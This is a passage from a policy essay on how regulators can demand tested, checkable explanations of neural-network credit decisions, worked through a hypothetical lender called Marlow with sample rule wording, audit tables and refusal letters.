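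None of this is possible if Marlow has deleted the model. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision, but it does not expressly require them to keep the model. Even 25 months can be too short, since the German judgments of October 2026 concerned letters that SCHUFA had sent three years earlier. Marlow should keep every version of the model for as long as anyone can dispute its decisions. It should also give the regulator each version's hash, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did. The regulator can then recognise the right model years later without having stored it.

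### What an audit report must contain

Interpretability has no agreed reporting standard. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop one together and offer some initial guidelines, each aimed at a known way of going wrong. Applied to Marlow, they would require the following:

| Evidence in the report | What must accompany it |
|---|---|
| Any finding | Results for all files or a random sample, including the failures |
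| An explanation that fits the files studied | Results for altered files and for kinds of applicant that the analysis left out |
| Any method that finds a pattern | The same method on a null baseline, with clearly worse results |
| A claim that something affects the score | An intervention, such as a test of necessity or sufficiency |
| A probe | An intervention on whatever the probe detected |
| Activation patching | Results with several kinds of comparison file, and how much they vary |
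| A feature from a sparse autoencoder | Its recall, and a check that absorption does not explain the missed cases |
| Pushing activations along a direction | Results on a varied set of files |

Lan and colleagues also propose tracking which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Suppose a report contains two claims: that irregular wages lowered this applicant's score by 12 points through one feature, and that the same feature explains most refusals of people with irregular wages. Later tests show that the feature misses half of such people. That undermines the second claim but not the first, which rests on an intervention in this applicant's own file. Without a record of the evidence for each claim, a reader might reject both or keep both.

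The guidelines are deliberately minimal, and Lan and colleagues warn against treating them as a definitive checklist. A regulator can sensibly use them to reject an incomplete report, but one that contains everything in the table can still be wrong.

### What a small authority can do itself

Most tests of inputs and outputs need a programmer, a connection to the lender's system and someone who understands statistics. If an authority tests 20 altered versions of each of 300 refused applications, it needs 6,000 scores, which a network like Marlow's could produce quickly. A language model costs more because the authority has to repeat each test. At 50 runs per version, that takes 300,000 runs, or $15,000 at an assumed 5 cents each. An authority could afford that for one investigation, but perhaps not for every lender every year.

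Work on a network's internals requires rarer skills. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that such work takes extensive computing power and expert labour, and that the tools, training and institutions for using it in governance do not exist at scale. But the paper is mostly about the largest AI models. Nubank's transaction network has 330 million parameters, which take up about 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes each, so it fits on an ordinary graphics processor. For a network of that size, people are likely to cost more than computers. A small authority could reasonably learn to run probes and interventions itself, and commission any work that involves training dictionaries or tracing circuits.

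METR's assessment at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much labor a deep investigation takes. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work, though the question was quite different from anything a lender's regulator would ask. Few authorities could devote that much work to each complaint, but they could devote it to one model that decides millions of applications.

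METR and Transluce took no payment from the companies they assessed. Hundreds of lenders cannot all rely on non-profits to test them for free, so somebody has to pay without buying influence over the result. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority can already appoint a specialist to review a firm and make the firm pay. In the EU, data protection authorities can draw on a shared pool of experts. An authority that commissions an audit should choose the auditor and write the questions itself, and exclude anyone who also sells the firm its explanation software.

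### Models that a lender rents

A lender that rents a language model from another company usually sends it text over the internet and gets text back. The lender can test inputs and outputs, but it cannot read activations, randomize the weights or keep a copy of the model. The vendor may also withdraw the version the lender used for last year's decisions. The lender must still give applicants the true reasons for its decisions, and passing on the vendor's marketing material does not satisfy that duty.

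Several laws help a regulator reach the vendor. If the vendor processes personal data on the lender's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to allow audits, and the authority's powers under Article 58 cover the vendor directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks' contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions must let the banks and their supervisors inspect and audit the vendor, but the Act does not cover every non-bank lender. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

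These rights are easier to use if the contract spells out what they mean for a neural network. The lender should negotiate a fixed model version, notice before any change, and storage of old versions for as long as the lender must keep old versions of its own models. The vendor can keep the weights and run an agreed experiment on its own machines, such as swapping readings between two files, while the regulator's expert watches and chooses the files and random controls.

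One audit of a model's internals could serve many lenders that rent the model, which would spread the cost. The audit could establish how well a method works on the model. Each lender would still have to test the model by applying the method to its own instructions and applicants, because a model's behaviour depends on the instructions it gets, as it did in the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks.

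If the vendor refuses all access to internals, the lender can still make claims about the effects of changes it has tested, but it should make none about which concepts the model represents or how it reaches its answers. A lender that needs to make those claims can instead use an open-weight model, whose weights it can download, keep and let an auditor alter.

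## Writing the requirement

A lender that rents a closed model cannot honestly comply with a rule that requires an account of the model's internals. A lender with full access could satisfy the rule's wording by submitting any one of the many lists or diagrams that fit its model. A workable rule therefore requires only statements that somebody can check, and specifies how to check them.

Lan and colleagues observe that regulations prescribe outcomes but leave the methods open. For instance, Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, but according to the accompanying guidance, the Act does not make clear how much transparency this takes.

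A law can sensibly leave the method open, because any tool it names may be obsolete in a few years, but if it also leaves the test open, each firm can decide what counts as success. Drafters could copy the approach of *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), which works out which properties the Act requires of an explanation, then ranks methods by whether they have them. A rule can likewise state the required property and the test for it, and let each firm choose its tool.

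### Demands to make now

Regulators can already require lenders to state which data they used, the main reasons for a refusal, and a change that would have led to approval. They can also require lenders to report results by group, and none of this needs access to the network's internals.

The statement of data used should cover every stage, including the transactions behind a summary. If a language model acts as an agent and gathers its own information, the lender also has to log what it looked up. Syed and colleagues expect compliance for such agents to depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on the agent's written reasoning. When a lender reports changes that would have led to approval, it should have to run the altered file through the exact system that refused the applicant. The rule should also specify which measures to report for each group (such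 as approval rates, default rates and returns) and how to estimate group membership where lenders may not ask about it.

The main reasons need the most careful drafting, because the lender has so many choices. A rule could read:

> The lender must state the factors that most lowered the applicant's score, up to four, in order of effect. It must measure these effects using the system that made the decision, relative to the average values for applicants who scored no more than 20 points above the pass mark in the previous year. It must combine overlapping factors into groups that it filed with the regulator in advance. It must record the score the applicant would have received with all the stated factors at those average values, and the largest rise in score that any unstated factor would have produced on its own.

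The last sentence lets an examiner catch both a false reason and a missing one. For Marlow's applicant, the shares were 25 points for credit utilisation and 15 for missed payments in one calculation, and 23 for irregular wages and 11 for gambling in another. Suppose that applicants who barely passed typically have regular wages and no gambling payments, and that neither pair of factors changes the effect of the other. The four shares then hold in a single calculation and total 74 points, so setting all four factors to the average values raises the score from 570 to 644. The total exceeds the 30-point shortfall because other parts of the file, such as a good income, count in the applicant's favour. If no other factor raises the score by more than 4 points, Marlow has not left out a main reason.

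### Demands that need error rates

A regulator sometimes has grounds to ask whether a model represents a particular concept, or how one fact in a file affected the score. Firms can answer such questions, but the answers are of little use without error rates, and the wrong error rate can mislead.

Suppose 1% of applicants have payments to a fertility clinic. Marlow finds a feature that responds to 90% of their files and to 5% of everyone else's. Among 10,000 applicants, it responds to 90 of the 100 who have such payments and to 495 who do not. It is right about 95% of all applicants, yet only 15% of the files it responds to contain the payments. A rule that asked for "95% accuracy" would let Marlow call this a fertility feature. Better wording would be:

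> A lender that claims its model represents and uses a concept must first define the concept and its subtypes. It must test its detector for the concept on enough randomly chosen new applications to include 100 examples of each subtype. It must report how often the detector misses each subtype, how often it responds when the concept is absent, and what share of its responses are correct. The lender must then alter the concept's representation within the range found in real applications, and report the effects on the model's score alongside those of random changes of the same size. If the effects are no larger than those of the random changes, the lender must withdraw the claim.

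A claim about a causal path also needs a measure of whether another analyst would find the same path. Mahale proposes that a regulator willing to tolerate a disagreement rate of α should accept a statement about a circuit only if at least 1 − α of the defensible analyses produce it. With a tolerance of 10%, at least nine in ten analyses must agree. In Mahale's experiment on GPT-2, only 41% of the analyses produced the most common statement. Agreement rose to 73% for the simplest version of the statement, which was written for a person affected by a decision and had only two possible answers, but even the loosest standard in the study required 80%.

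The rule has two weaknesses. Analysts can agree because their methods share a fault, so the firm still needs interventions. A firm can also raise agreement by making its statement vaguer, so the regulator must first specify what the statement must contain, such as the features on the path and the points that pass through each.

Standardising the analysis is also harder than it looks. In Mahale's data, the method of switching off parts of the model and the choice of comparison text together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. But fixing the switching-off method only reduced disagreement between the final statements from 73% to 70%. The performance measure had almost no effect on circuit size but the largest effect on the statements. A standards body should therefore measure how each choice affects the statement the firm files.

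### Demands to leave out

Drafters can easily write a demand that no current method can meet:

> The provider must submit a complete list of the features its model uses and confirm that none represents a protected characteristic.

A firm can comply only by treating its dictionary as a complete list of the model's features, so a careless firm would pass where an honest one would have to admit that it can't comply. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the problem of credibly claiming that a dangerous mechanism is absent as "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. A lender would face the same problem in claiming that its model contains no proxy for ethnic origin.

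The demand would produce certificates like this one, which a regulator should reject:

> We examined our credit model with state-of-the-art interpretability tools. We identified all 65,536 of its features and labelled them with 97% precision. None relates to race, sex or religion. We therefore certify that the model is fully explainable and free of bias.

The firm chose 65,536 as the size of its dictionary, so "all" has no basis. The 97% could measure how well the labels predict the features without measuring anything about the cases that the features miss. In the third sentence, the firm reports that a search found nothing, but it doesn't show that the search could have found something. "Free of bias" is a claim about results, and the firm offers no results. The certificate also omits the model's version, so no one could repeat the work.

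The regulator could instead require the lender to list which signs of a protected characteristic it tested for, the smallest effect each test would have detected, and the results. A lender can do this truthfully even if the list is short.

### Accepting less than a full explanation

A lender can meet every one of these demands now in force without understanding how its model works. Legislators have several options, and the most permissive is to accept this lack of understanding.

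*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, makes the best case for letting regulators accept a complex model that performs better, provided the bank adds safeguards. The paper acknowledges that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. But as CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, summarises the reasoning, strict rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced models and deprive banks of better tools for managing risk. How much a bank must explain should therefore depend on how it uses the model, with less required for an internal chatbot than for a system that affects customers.

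Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest restricting the use of complex models for setting a bank's capital to certain kinds of risk, or setting a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates. They also list options from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. An insurer could use a complex model only to challenge a simpler one, switch to a simpler model where the risks are high, or pass unfamiliar cases to a person.

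The argument is persuasive for the bank's own risk, because the bank may not need to know every step of a model that predicts losses well if a capital floor limits the damage when it fails. But neither a capital floor nor better data management gives a refused applicant a reason. Legislators can reasonably accept an incomplete account of the model's internals, but they should not accept accuracy in return for a weaker duty to give tested reasons.

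### Barring models that cannot give reasons

Under the CFPB's withdrawn circular, by contrast, a lender could not use a model too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) proposes restricting fully automated decisions to models that are interpretable in themselves, such as a decision tree whose path anyone can follow. Douglas argues that methods like SHAP and LIME only approximate a complex model, so their output is not a reliable basis for overturning an unfair decision.

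This objection is strong against an untested list of reasons, but it does not apply to a rescored file, which shows what the real system does. Douglas also opposes automated predictions of matters that depend on human choice, such as default on a car loan. That would also rule out automated refusals based on a simple scorecard, so this second objection is about prediction, not neural networks.

A ban works better as a penalty than as a condition of entry. It is hard to judge in advance whether a model "cannot give reasons", but an examiner can test a random sample of notices. If too many contain false reasons, the lender should have to stop using that model to refuse people until it can pass the test. That gives the lender a reason to choose a model it can explain, and the legislator does not have to decide which designs qualify.

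### Requiring models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the classic case for a stricter rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation that perfectly matched a complex model could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. On structured data with meaningful columns, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Rudin proposed barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require firms to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

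The milder version suits lending. Nubank's network ranked risky customers 1.25% better than its boosted trees, so a regulator could ask whether that gain justifies making the reasons for a decision harder to find. The comparison should include a plain scorecard, because boosted trees can also be hard to follow. But Rudin's argument is weaker for free text and raw transactions, which have no meaningful columns until somebody creates them.

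Researchers have since tried to make neural networks themselves more readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with so few connections has less room to mix concepts. The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones that predicted code equally well, and looked for the smallest circuit in each that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in the ordinary models.

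One circuit determines whether a quotation should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The circuit has nine connections. A different circuit counts open brackets by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the count and cause mistakes. They were right, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. With that kind of explanation, a lender could predict which applicants its model will misjudge.

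Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The researchers have trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and consider the method infeasible for the most capable models. Some concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. A bank with a small transaction network might be able to afford a hundredfold increase in computing power, but these experiments used code and simple stories, not payments.

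Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, chose a cheaper design. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs and has 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, it rewrites the activation as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k combines directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, u combines directions for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. The model's last step is linear, so its score for any possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's decomposition, this sum is part of the model's own computation.

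Named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the output's size on average. A regulator could easily mistake that figure for the share from named concepts alone. If named concepts contributed 50%, unnamed ones 37% and the remainder 13%, then 87% would come from concepts but only 50% from named ones. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100%, but it made the model noticeably less capable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier designs with the same compromise, in which an unnamed path limits how much performance is lost by forcing everything through named concepts.

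Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The added parts make up only 4% of its parameters. This is good evidence that a model with named concepts need not take a hundred times as much computing power to train.

Two problems remain for a lender. First, a named concept can carry hidden information, as when "sports" also encodes gender, so the lender has to test each label. Second, everything before the sum is an ordinary network, so Marlow could learn that "gambling" took exactly six points off the score without learning how the network recognised gambling. Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee does not make the whole model understandable.

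Requiring such designs by law would be premature because no lender has shown that one works on credit files. A regulator can still reward them, for example by asking for fewer tests of a concept's effect when the model's structure makes that effect exact.

### Relying on results and liability

Regulators could also leave the models themselves unregulated and hold lenders responsible for what their models do. This would catch a harmful proxy that nobody had thought to look for, and lenders would have a financial reason to find it first. Federal examiners in the United States partly worked this way until recently. In 2025, according to Lan and colleagues, the CFPB's examiners searched for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning models that serve the lender's purpose with less harm to a protected group. They also checked models with more than 1,000 variables for proxies.

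The CFPB's 2026 rule ended disparate-impact liability under ECOA, which was the main ground for such searches. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* concludes that the risk to lenders has moved from federal supervisors to state enforcement and private lawsuits, and cites New Jersey's new disparate-impact rules.

A legislator should both require reasons for decisions and impose liability for results, because the two rules catch different faults. A lender, for example, may treat every group equally and still refuse one person because of an error in their file. That person is unlikely to sue without knowing what the error was.

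### Whether interpretability is ready to support legal duties

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for interpretability research in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He predicted that within five to ten years researchers would be able to examine a model somewhat as doctors examine a brain with an MRI scan, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. Yet he opposed making companies do such scans at that stage, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test their models.

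A disclosure duty would cost lenders little. Marlow would list the internal tests it ran, including those that failed. But a lender that ran no tests would have little to disclose. Amodei also describes opacity as a legal barrier to using AI for mortgage decisions. That is only partly true, because the law requires reasons, and a lender can often establish those by rescoring files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since Amodei writes that it will try to sell interpretability to industries that value explanations.

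Sengupta and colleagues argue that training a model to give better answers does not verify what happens inside it, and that auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers need evidence of what causes its behaviour. They propose unalterable logs that link each of a model's decisions to a circuit. An insurer could base its premiums on how robust the important circuits are, and a buyer could require traceability in a contract. They accept that this could produce "explanation theater", convincing stories that fail under scrutiny, and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour.

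That concession damages the proposal more than the paper acknowledges. If a second analyst would have found a different circuit, an unalterable log of the circuit is only a permanent record of one analyst's choices. The paper's suggestion of trial audits on medium-sized open models is better, because a regulator could learn from them without making anyone's loan depend on the results.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the search for detailed mechanisms has failed and should get fewer resources. They reason that a leading model fills terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite a popular method of highlighting the important parts of an image, which gave nearly the same result after researchers had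 randomised layers of the network. In another of their examples, a months-long study of a 70-billion-parameter model found neurons involved in one task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They would instead study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about compression is a very good reason not to demand a model's full logic. It is a weaker objection to demanding an account of one refusal, which has to explain a 30-point shortfall rather than terabytes of weights. Some later work also has a better record. Karvonen and Marks nearly closed the racial gaps in hiring decisions by editing activations. But they edited a pattern across many neurons, so the result supports the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend at least as much as it supports their opponents. The edit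 also had side effects, which suggests that superposition affects the alternative too.

The two sides disagree less about the law than their titles suggest. They are arguing mainly about research funding and the safety of very capable models. Amodei did not want mandatory scans in 2025, and the sceptics give no reason to want them. The evidence best supports Mahale's position that circuits carry information but do not yet meet the standard that a legal filing presumes.

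### Writing in a review date

Because interpretability methods are changing quickly, the statute should contain the permanent duty to give true, intelligible and tested reasons, and an annex should contain the tests. The regulator should have to review the annex every two years, or sooner if a method clearly improves or fails. The old annex should stay in force until a new one replaces it. Otherwise firms could escape their duties by delaying the review.

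The review needs evidence that does not come from the firms' own reports. A regulator could commission a set of credit models, plant a known proxy in half of them, and have independent teams identify which ones contain it. If the teams found 90% of the planted proxies, raised false alarms on no more than 5% of the clean models, and largely agreed with one another, the regulator could start requiring lenders to run the same search. A planted proxy may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, so the regulator could not certify that a lender's model has no proxy just because the search found none.

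American bank supervisors could begin with their planned request for information on AI. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, describes the supervisors' new guidance as based on materiality, meaning how much depends on a model. An annex could apply the same principle by reserving the expensive tests for models that decide many people's applications.

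### The notices for Marlow's applicant

Under US law, the central part of Marlow's notice could be very short:

> We could not approve your application. The principal reasons were:
>
> - share of your credit limit in use too high
> - irregular dates of wage payments
> - missed payments in the past 24 months
> - gambling payments

Marlow can write "too high" because each time it lowered that figure, the score rose. It also has to add the standard ECOA notice of rights and, if it used a credit report, the disclosures the FCRA requires.

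The reasons are true and specific, but the applicant cannot tell from them how close the decision was or what would have changed it. For instance, lower utilisation alone could have been enough. The applicant also cannot tell from the notice that a neural network processed two years of their transactions.

If the applicant lived in Austria and Marlow had refused the loan automatically, its answer to a request under the GDPR could read:

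> Our system refused your application automatically because you scored 570 and needed 600. We used your income, your missed payments in the past 24 months, the share of your credit limit in use, and all payments into and out of your account over the past two years. One model summarises the account payments, and a second combines that summary with the other three figures to calculate your score. We cannot describe every pattern that the first model detects. Compared with applicants who only just passed, you lost 25 points for using 80% of your credit limit, 23 for wages that arrived on irregular dates, 15 for two missed payments and 11 for gambling payments. You gained points for other parts of your file, including your income. We would have approved you if you had used your savings to reduce your credit use from 80% to 40% of your limit. We would also have approved you if your wages had arrived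 on the same day each month and you had made no gambling payments. We may change our models, so neither change guarantees approval in future. You can ask for a copy of your data, correct mistakes, send us new information and have a member of staff review the decision.

The 40% figure comes from testing a realistic action. If Marlow edits only the utilisation column, 45% is enough for a score of 600. But suppose the transfer from savings reduces the score to 596. At 40% utilisation, it reaches 601.

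This letter gives the applicant much more useful information, but it still doesn't explain how the first model detects irregular wages, or why such wages should count against anyone. It also doesn't mention ethnic origin, or that when Marlow retrained its scorer 100 times, 35 versions would have approved this applicant. Under the German judgments, people have no right to information about a score's scientific soundness, so Marlow could probably leave out the retraining result.

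The regulator's file should include it. For this one decision, the file would contain:

| Subject | What Marlow records | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Stored copies of both networks, their hashes, and a rerun that gives 570 | Why training produced these networks |
| Main reasons | The baseline, the groups, the four shares, the score of 644 with all four factors at baseline, and the 4-point limit for any other factor | Whether another baseline would have suited this applicant better |
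| Routes to approval | The altered files, with scores of 601 and 604 | Changes that nobody tested |
| Irregular wages | A rise of 18 points with regular dates, against one or two for random changes, and 9 points traced through two features | The route of the other 9 points |
| Applicants' names | 3,000 pairs, with no changed decision and no score that moved by more than two points | Whether the transactions reveal ethnic origin |
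| Results by group | Approval and default rates, and the likely error in estimating who belongs to each group | The cause of any gap |
| Retraining | 35 approvals in 100 versions | Whether this applicant would have repaid |

Marlow should fill in the last column itself, and the person responsible for the model should sign it. Otherwise, an examiner who opens the file three years later could read the clean result on names as evidence that the model ignores ethnic origin, which Marlow never tested.
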